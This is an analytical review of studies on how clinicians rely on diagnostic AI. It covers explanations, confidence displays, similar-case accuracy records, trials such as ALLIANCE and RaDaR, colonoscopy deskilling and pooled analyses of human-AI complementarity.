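*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026), an article on a health AI company's website, describes a randomised trial in *The Lancet Digital Health* in which under-reliance was also the larger problem. Between February and August 2023, 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians each looked for bleeding on 50 head CT scans. They worked without AI, with AI predictions, and with predictions plus markings on the scan. The advice was right in 80% of cases. Rejecting correct advice reduced performance more than following wrong advice did, and was associated with high uncertainty.

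This result depends partly on how often the AI is right. Suppose a reader rejects 15% of correct advice and follows half of the wrong advice. If the AI is right on 80 of 100 scans, she makes 12 mistakes by rejecting its advice and 10 by following it. If it is right on 95, she makes about 14 mistakes by rejecting its advice and two or three by following it. Wrong advice is still much more likely to cause a mistake on any given scan, but it occurs on far fewer scans.

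A count of mistakes also leaves out how serious they are. Overlooking a bleed can kill a patient, while a false alarm may only lead a colleague to look again. Under-reliance is most harmful when the clinician dismisses a correct warning, and over-reliance is most harmful when she accepts a false all-clear.

The article's headline overstates the evidence for explanations. Compared with no AI, correct advice with markings improved accuracy with an odds ratio of 1.84, which would raise a reader's accuracy from 80% to 88%. This comparison doesn't show that the markings added anything to the bare prediction, and it excludes the cases where the AI was wrong. Yesil reports only one advantage over bare predictions, which is that readers rated the marked scans as slightly more useful.

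### Showing the model's confidence

A confidence score is a more direct warning than an explanation. Zhang and colleagues tested confidence scores in 2020 with 72 online workers who were not clinicians. The workers predicted from eight facts, such as age and occupation, whether people in the 1994 US census earned over $50,000. They answered first, then chose between their own answer and one from a machine-learning model trained on the same census. Some also saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people, a figure calculated from its confidence.

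Workers who didn't see the model's confidence relied on the model about equally at all confidence levels. Those who saw it relied on the model more when it was over 80% confident and, if anything, slightly less when it was under 60% confident. A confidence display should have this effect, but it didn't significantly change the accuracy of the workers' final answers.

The model was right on 75% of the cases and the workers on 65%. The workers were less accurate at every confidence level, even the lowest. Their own answers were therefore no better than the model's when the display gave them a reason to think for themselves, and they usually already agreed with the model when the display encouraged them to follow it.

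The same paper's test of explanations is weaker evidence than its wide use in this debate suggests, because only nine people saw the explanation, a chart of how much each fact had contributed to the prediction. They relied on the model about equally at all confidence levels, as did people without the chart, but a test this small could easily miss a moderate benefit.

### Showing the model's record on similar cases

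A clinician could also see how often the model has been right about patients like hers. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) recommends this for physicians, based on a study in which 272 American adults recruited online predicted incomes, not diagnoses. This is almost certainly the same study as in *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), since the number of participants, the design and several authors match.

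The AI was a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, and it was right on 80% of the cases. For the record on similar cases, the researchers trained a further decision tree to separate the model's mistakes from its correct predictions. The tree sorted people into groups by characteristics such as age and working hours, and the display gave the model's accuracy for the relevant group. After ten practice cases, each participant predicted 40 incomes:

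| Information from the AI | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and the model's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and its confidence | 82.5% |
| Prediction and its accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. Stating the model's overall accuracy can't help anyone tell good predictions from bad ones, so its failure isn't surprising. Participants also learned after every case whether they had been right, so they could roughly estimate the model's accuracy without being told.

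The record on similar cases did no better than ordinary confidence. The spread of scores suggests that its 2.5-point advantage over the bare prediction could be due to chance. The people without AI were also recruited separately, while the others were randomly assigned to their groups.

With confidence scores, participants were slightly more accurate than both the model and people working alone, beating the model by one case in 40. This narrowly qualifies as complementarity. It was probably possible here because people alone were almost as accurate as the model, while the workers in Zhang and her co-authors' study were ten points behind.

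The researchers also deliberately included eight cases, out of 40, in which the model was wrong. In four of these, both displays correctly indicated that the model was less reliable than usual, and in the other four, both wrongly indicated that it was more reliable. The displays helped in the first four cases. The odds of following the model were 39% lower among people who saw confidence scores, and 45% lower among those who saw its record on similar cases, than among people who saw only the prediction.

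With the second kind, the odds of following the wrong prediction were 2.8 times as high with confidence scores and 1.9 times as high with the record on similar cases. The difference between the two displays was not significant. Gurney and colleagues nevertheless call the record on similar cases "especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident". It may have been less harmful than a confidence score in those cases, but in Behzad and colleagues' results, people followed wrong advice more often with it than with no information about reliability.

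The idea still suggests a better use for case retrieval. In the two randomised experiments with physicians, the example images always had the diagnosis that the AI had predicted, so they could only show what that disease looks like. A system could instead retrieve the most similar past patients, whatever their diagnosis, and show the model's prediction and the actual diagnosis for each. A dermatologist could then see, for example, that five of the eight similar moles the model had classified as melanoma were harmless.

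Such a record must come from patients the model didn't learn from. Behzad et al.'s random forest was right on 90% of its training cases but only 80% of new ones, so an archive of training images would make a model look more reliable than it is.

### More accurate physicians with more confident mistakes

Physicians also need to know how far to trust their final diagnosis. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, measured this in a randomised trial of 76 physicians. Working without help, each physician first diagnosed five patients with rare diseases from written records. They then reconsidered the same cases with either an internet search alone or an internet search and RaDaR, a language model the researchers built from a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1.

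Physicians with RaDaR were right in 49.4% of cases, compared with 28.0% for those with only the internet. But their confidence calibration error was higher, at 0.48 compared with 0.39 (P = 0.02). This error is the average gap between each confidence rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the diagnosis, coded as 1 if right and 0 if wrong.

This measure doesn't isolate calibration, because it also depends on accuracy. If a physician is right in 28% of cases and always 28% confident, her confidence matches her accuracy, but her error is 0.28 × 0.72 + 0.72 × 0.28, or about 0.40. If she is right in 49% of cases and always 49% confident, her error is about 0.50. These values are very close to the two results in the trial, so the higher error with RaDaR could arise without any physician becoming overconfident.

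The confidence ratings for wrong diagnoses are better evidence of a problem. Physicians gave one of the two highest ratings to 65.9% of their wrong diagnoses with RaDaR and to 27.1% with only the internet. Confidence in correct diagnoses was similarly high in both groups. Confidence was therefore a much poorer guide to whether a diagnosis was correct when physicians used RaDaR. Those who used only the internet were often less sure when they were wrong, which is when they would need to order another test or ask a colleague.

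RaDaR reduced the share of diagnoses that were wrong from 72% to 51%, but the share that were wrong and made with confidence rose from about 20% to 33%. Chen and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, and the cases were written records rather than live patients. The trial also didn't test whether physicians were so confident because of RaDaR's reasoning, its ranking of diseases or simply having its support.

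### When the model is confidently wrong

A confidence display can warn only of mistakes the model is unsure about. Suppose a model is 95% confident about each of 100 lesions and right about 95 of them. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it is the same for the five mistakes as for the correct diagnoses. The display therefore can't help a dermatologist find the mistakes, and it gives her a reason not to look for them. The log-odds rule has the same weakness, since at a base rate of 50% it overrides such a model only if the clinician is more than 95% sure of the opposite.

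Confidence can be even less useful when a clinician and the model disagree, which is the only time she has to choose between their answers. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, observed this in a trivia competition. Teams of experienced players answered each question, then saw the answers, confidence and reasons of two AI agents built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the humans and the AI disagreed, using the model's confidence to choose an answer worked about as well as chance. One agent was 93% confident that carbon is the element midway between boron and fluorine, while the other was 87% confident in the correct answer, nitrogen.

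The competition used questions designed to be difficult for AI, so confidence may be more useful in an ordinary clinic. But a second AI isn't necessarily a safeguard. When one of the two agents repeated a team's wrong answer, the players became surer of it, and the team failed to adopt the other agent's correct suggestion in 64.5% of cases.

The remaining useful signals come from sources other than the model's confidence. One is the clinician's own diagnosis, especially if she made it before seeing the model's and based it on information the model didn't have. Another is the opinion of a colleague who hasn't seen the AI's answer, although the tiebreakers in Berger and colleagues' study rejected fewer than half of the AI's wrong answers.

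The model's record on similar cases with confirmed diagnoses can also reveal confident mistakes. Suppose a model has learned to associate rulers with melanoma and is 95% confident about a mole photographed beside one, but was right about only 12 of the 20 most similar lesions (60%). With so few cases, its true accuracy for such lesions could be anywhere from 36% to 81%, still well below 95%. If no one had caught this kind of mistake before, however, the record would look as reassuring as the confidence score.

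Explanations help most when the clinician can check them against the patient. In the trivia competition, explanations that cited specific clues in the question helped teams abandon wrong answers 12% more often. But Gor and colleagues also found that players trusted explanations with superficial features, such as quotations, although coherent reasoning was a better sign that the AI was right.

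## Clinical trials, routine practice and pooled reviews

Nearly all the experiments on explanations and wrong advice gave clinicians recorded images or written questions. A doctor in a hospital can also examine the patient, order another test or ask the patient to come back in a week. Product trials and hospital records can show whether the experimental findings also apply in hospitals, and reviews can show whether they are consistent across many experiments.

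### A certified diagnostic assistant

Prof. Valmed is a language model built for doctors. It received the European Union's CE mark in March 2025, which allows its makers to sell it for medical use. Kremer, Knitza and colleagues tested it in a randomised trial called ALLIANCE, which they published in 2026 as a preprint without peer review. Eighty-two physicians in Germany and Norway diagnosed three rheumatology cases, either with Prof. Valmed or with their usual resources. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) and Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) give these results:

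| | With Prof. Valmed | With usual resources |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis right, before any help | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| First diagnosis right, with help | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Right diagnosis among three, with help | 49.2% | 39.2% |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

The percentages fit groups of 42 and 40 physicians, which would mean both groups went from 28 correct first diagnoses to 42. Prof. Valmed therefore saved almost two minutes per case without making the first diagnosis more accurate. The trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit, since even the ten-point lead in top-3 accuracy wasn't significant (P = 0.291).

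The cases were also written summaries of published case reports, so ALLIANCE still did not reproduce the conditions of a clinic. All three described rare diseases, and only about a quarter of the physicians were rheumatologists. With just three cases, the result depends heavily on how well Prof. Valmed happened to perform on each.

In the trial, Prof. Valmed alone ranked the correct diagnosis first in 33.3% of cases, exactly as often as the physicians who used it, but the tool was no better than an ordinary search. This doesn't fit Yesil Science's argument that these models perform well on their own but that this ability doesn't carry over into doctors' decisions. The researchers' exploratory analyses found substantial over-reliance and little under-reliance, as one would expect if many physicians simply adopted the tool's answer.

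The physicians' confidence rose more than their accuracy. In the Prof. Valmed group, average confidence rose from 39% to 57% while accuracy rose from 22% to 33%, so the over–under index rose from +0.17 to +0.24. Confidence also rose in the other group, and Yesil Science reports no significant difference in confidence between the two, although MedPage Today presents the Prof. Valmed result as an effect of the AI. Looking a case up seems to have made physicians more overconfident whichever tool they used.

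Still, about two thirds of the physicians who used Prof. Valmed called it trustworthy, and over 80% said they would use it again, though only 36% found it easy to correct mistakes with it.

ALLIANCE can't show whether any kind of explanation helped, because it tested Prof. Valmed as a whole, including whatever the product displayed alongside its diagnoses. The trial's registration, Philipps University Marburg's *Evaluation of a Retrieval Augmented Large Language Model as a Diagnostic Copilot*, describes a comparison between access to the product and conventional decision support. The researchers measured physicians' confidence but used no rule to combine it with the model's.

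### What other trials compared

An older trial found no significant benefit from ChatGPT Plus, but for a different reason than in ALLIANCE, where the tool had little to offer physicians. UVA Health's *Does AI Improve Doctors' Diagnoses?* describes 50 physicians who diagnosed complex written cases. Median accuracy was 76.3% with ChatGPT Plus and 73.7% with conventional resources. ChatGPT alone scored over 92%, about 16 points higher than the physicians who used it.

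The researchers suspect that their own carefully written prompts account for some of ChatGPT's 92% score. The physicians may never have seen answers that good, so the gap may not be the severe under-reliance it looks like.

Some of the ALLIANCE researchers had earlier run a similar trial with medical students, with almost the reverse results. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with a language model showed complementarity: they were more accurate than both students with conventional resources and the model alone. They also took longer, at 505 seconds per case compared with 287. Perhaps they used the extra time to check the model's suggestions, but the differences in models and participants between the two trials could also explain the contrasting results.

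None of these three trials compared the AI's advice with and without reasons. Ahn's *Impact of an Evidence-Based Large Language Model (LLM) Diagnostic Decision Support System* describes a trial in South Korea that randomly assigned emergency physicians to three groups, one of which received AI support with its rationale. This design still randomises doctors, so it measures their diagnoses, not patient outcomes.

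According to *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026), large prospective trials of cancer screening, such as MASAI for breast cancer, suggest that AI can cut radiologists' workload by up to 44% without lowering detection rates. The saving comes mainly from filtering out low-risk cases, much like the deferral rules that send only uncertain cases to a clinician. These trials don't show what helps a radiologist who disagrees with the AI about a particular image.

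### Colonoscopy without AI after AI

Studies of routine practice can show how working with AI for months affects what doctors do without it, which a short trial can't. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after several centres introduced it. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

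Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI arrived and in 22.4% of 648 examinations in the three months after. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the six-point drop, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Scientific American writes that the doctors' performance dropped whenever the system was unavailable. That wording attributes the drop to the AI, but the study was observational and patients were not randomly assigned to examinations with or without AI, so the drop could have other causes. If doctors tended to use the AI for patients who were more likely to have adenomas, the remaining patients would have had fewer to find.

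Such selection could matter a great deal, because patients aged 60 or over had 3.6 times the odds of a detected adenoma. But the drop didn't shrink when Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.69, while the raw rates imply about 0.73. Unmeasured differences could still explain part of the result.

The study also had no comparison centres without AI over the same months, so other changes at the time, such as a heavier workload, could have lowered detection too. The Hospitalist reports that the detection rate fell at every centre, as one would expect if the AI was responsible, but by very different amounts, which suggests that local conditions also played a part.

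Even if the AI did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Healthcare in Europe (2025) quotes an expert who calls the study the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. In their conclusion, Budzyń and colleagues refer more cautiously to a negative effect on behaviour. They suggest that doctors used to AI may become less motivated and focused. A doctor who expects a machine to point out polyps may search less carefully but still recognise every polyp she looks at. Three months also seems a short time for an experienced specialist to lose that ability. The difference matters in practice because a reminder might restore attention, while lost skill would require retraining.

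The study also does not show that patients were harmed. Doctors found six cancers in the 795 earlier examinations and eight in the 648 later ones, which is far too few to compare.

Either kind of decline would be a problem for trust calibration, because a clinician's confidence is useful alongside the model's only if her own diagnoses are accurate enough. If a clinician is right in 70% of cases, a model is right in 80%, and their errors have a correlation of 0.33, she can add at most 1.1 percentage points to the model's accuracy, by Steyvers and colleagues' formula. If her accuracy fell by six points, to 64%, she could add only about 0.1 points.

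If a doctor's accuracy falls, her confidence might not, since doctors often don't find out what they have missed. A formula fitted to her record from before the AI arrived would then give her opinion too much weight. If doctors record their answers before seeing the AI's, the hospital could at least notice the decline.

### What 106 experiments show together

The largest pooled analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), covers many tasks besides medicine. It includes 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, which allowed a direct test of complementarity.

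They expressed every result as Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of individual scores. The combination of person and AI scored −0.23 (95% interval −0.39 to −0.07) compared with whichever of the two did better alone. If scores follow a normal distribution, a random score from the combination would beat a random score from the better one alone about 44% of the time. The combination scored +0.64 compared with people alone. AI therefore helped people on average, but leaving the task to the stronger of the two would have produced better results.

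The result depended strongly on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

An earlier set of experiments shows both patterns with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by copying it. People classifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. The hotel group also had very little to add, because by Steyvers and colleagues' formula, even perfectly combining judgments that are right 55% and 73% of the time, with unrelated errors, would reach only about 73.4%.

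Showing the AI's explanations or confidence made no significant difference to the result. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers may want to shift their attention from these features to questions such as how people and AI should divide the work. Only three of the experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of a task in advance, and their average effect was positive (g = 0.22) but far from significant.

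This is weaker evidence against explanations than it sounds, because the analysis mostly compares experiments that showed explanations with other experiments that didn't, and these also differed in their tasks, participants and AI models. Such differences, rather than chance, accounted for 97.7% of the variation between results, so the analysis could easily miss a modest benefit or harm. It also treats heat maps, written reasons and other explanations as one category. The stepwise reader studies are a better test, though most found no significant gain in accuracy either.

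AI models have also become much stronger since 2023. KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) reports on a study in *Science* in which an OpenAI reasoning model diagnosed real emergency patients at a Boston hospital from their records. At each of three points between arrival and admission, the model had only the information available to doctors at that time. Overall, its diagnoses were more accurate than those of two experienced physicians.

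Vaccaro and colleagues found that when AI alone outperformed people alone, people using AI did worse than the AI alone but improved the most over working unaided (g = 0.74). If models are now often better at diagnosis than clinicians, this applies to clinicians who use them.

The emergency study compared the model with physicians working without it, and the model read only text, so the study doesn't show that the model should replace doctors. David Reich of the Mount Sinai Health System, who wasn't involved in the study, told KIOS that the open question is how to introduce such a model in ways that improve care.

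### Reviews of explanations and trust

Explanations could also change how much clinicians trust AI, which the pooled analysis of performance doesn't cover. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust*, found ten studies of this up to March 2023. Explanations increased trust in five and had no significant effect in three. In the other two, the effect depended on the explanation.

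All five favourable studies relied on what clinicians said about their own trust. The largest was a survey of 295 physicians in Taiwan, who were more inclined to trust and use AI if they found its results easier to understand. Another didn't clearly report how many clinicians took part. Rosenbacke and colleagues rated the risk of bias as moderate or higher in all ten studies.

Two of the less favourable studies are more informative because they measured more than trust. Gaube and colleagues found that marks on X-rays had little or no effect on physicians' trust, yet internal and emergency medicine physicians diagnosed more accurately with the marks (P = 0.042). Radiologists showed no significant benefit. A review limited to trust has to count this study as showing "no effect".

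Naiseh and colleagues studied 41 physicians and pharmacists who assessed an AI's chemotherapy recommendations. Explanations made them more inclined to accept the recommendations but didn't help them spot the wrong ones, so reliance rose without becoming better calibrated. In an earlier study by the same team, some clinicians skipped the explanations, and others misread them or used them only to confirm what they already thought. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore warn that more trust isn't always an improvement.

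Borra and colleagues reviewed cancer imaging research from 2023 to 2025. They conclude that explanations can measurably increase clinicians' confidence and reduce false positives, but call the effect fragile. They state this conclusion without saying how many studies measured false positives and how many asked clinicians for their opinion, so the conclusion doesn't show how much of the favourable evidence concerns accuracy.

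Much of the rest of their review is unfavourable to explanations. They cite a meta-analysis of 67 studies in which explanation methods misrepresented the model's reasoning in about 55% to 68% of cases. In simulations, heat maps increased radiologists' reporting time by about a third. They credit TCAV with exposing hidden biases, such as one model's association of a staining protocol with cancer. However, TCAV missed the instrument shortcut in Storås and colleagues' endoscopy study.

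Borra and colleagues also report that radiologists override AI recommendations less often when the model's confidence is transparent and well calibrated. Fewer overrides could mean either better calibrated trust or more over-reliance.

A broader 2026 review of medical imaging, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, does count evidence on opinions and decisions separately. In it, 24 of 33 assessments of trust or confidence were positive (73%), as were 23 of 34 assessments of clinical decisions (68%). The results for decisions look almost as favourable, but some of those assessments measured how often clinicians agreed with the AI, which also rises when clinicians over-rely on it.

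Other studies compared clinicians' accuracy before and after they received help. In one of the review's main examples, accuracy in neurosurgical diagnosis rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with AI assistance that included a type of heat map. The AI's diagnosis alone could have produced that gain, as it produced most of the gain in Chanda and colleagues' three-round melanoma study.
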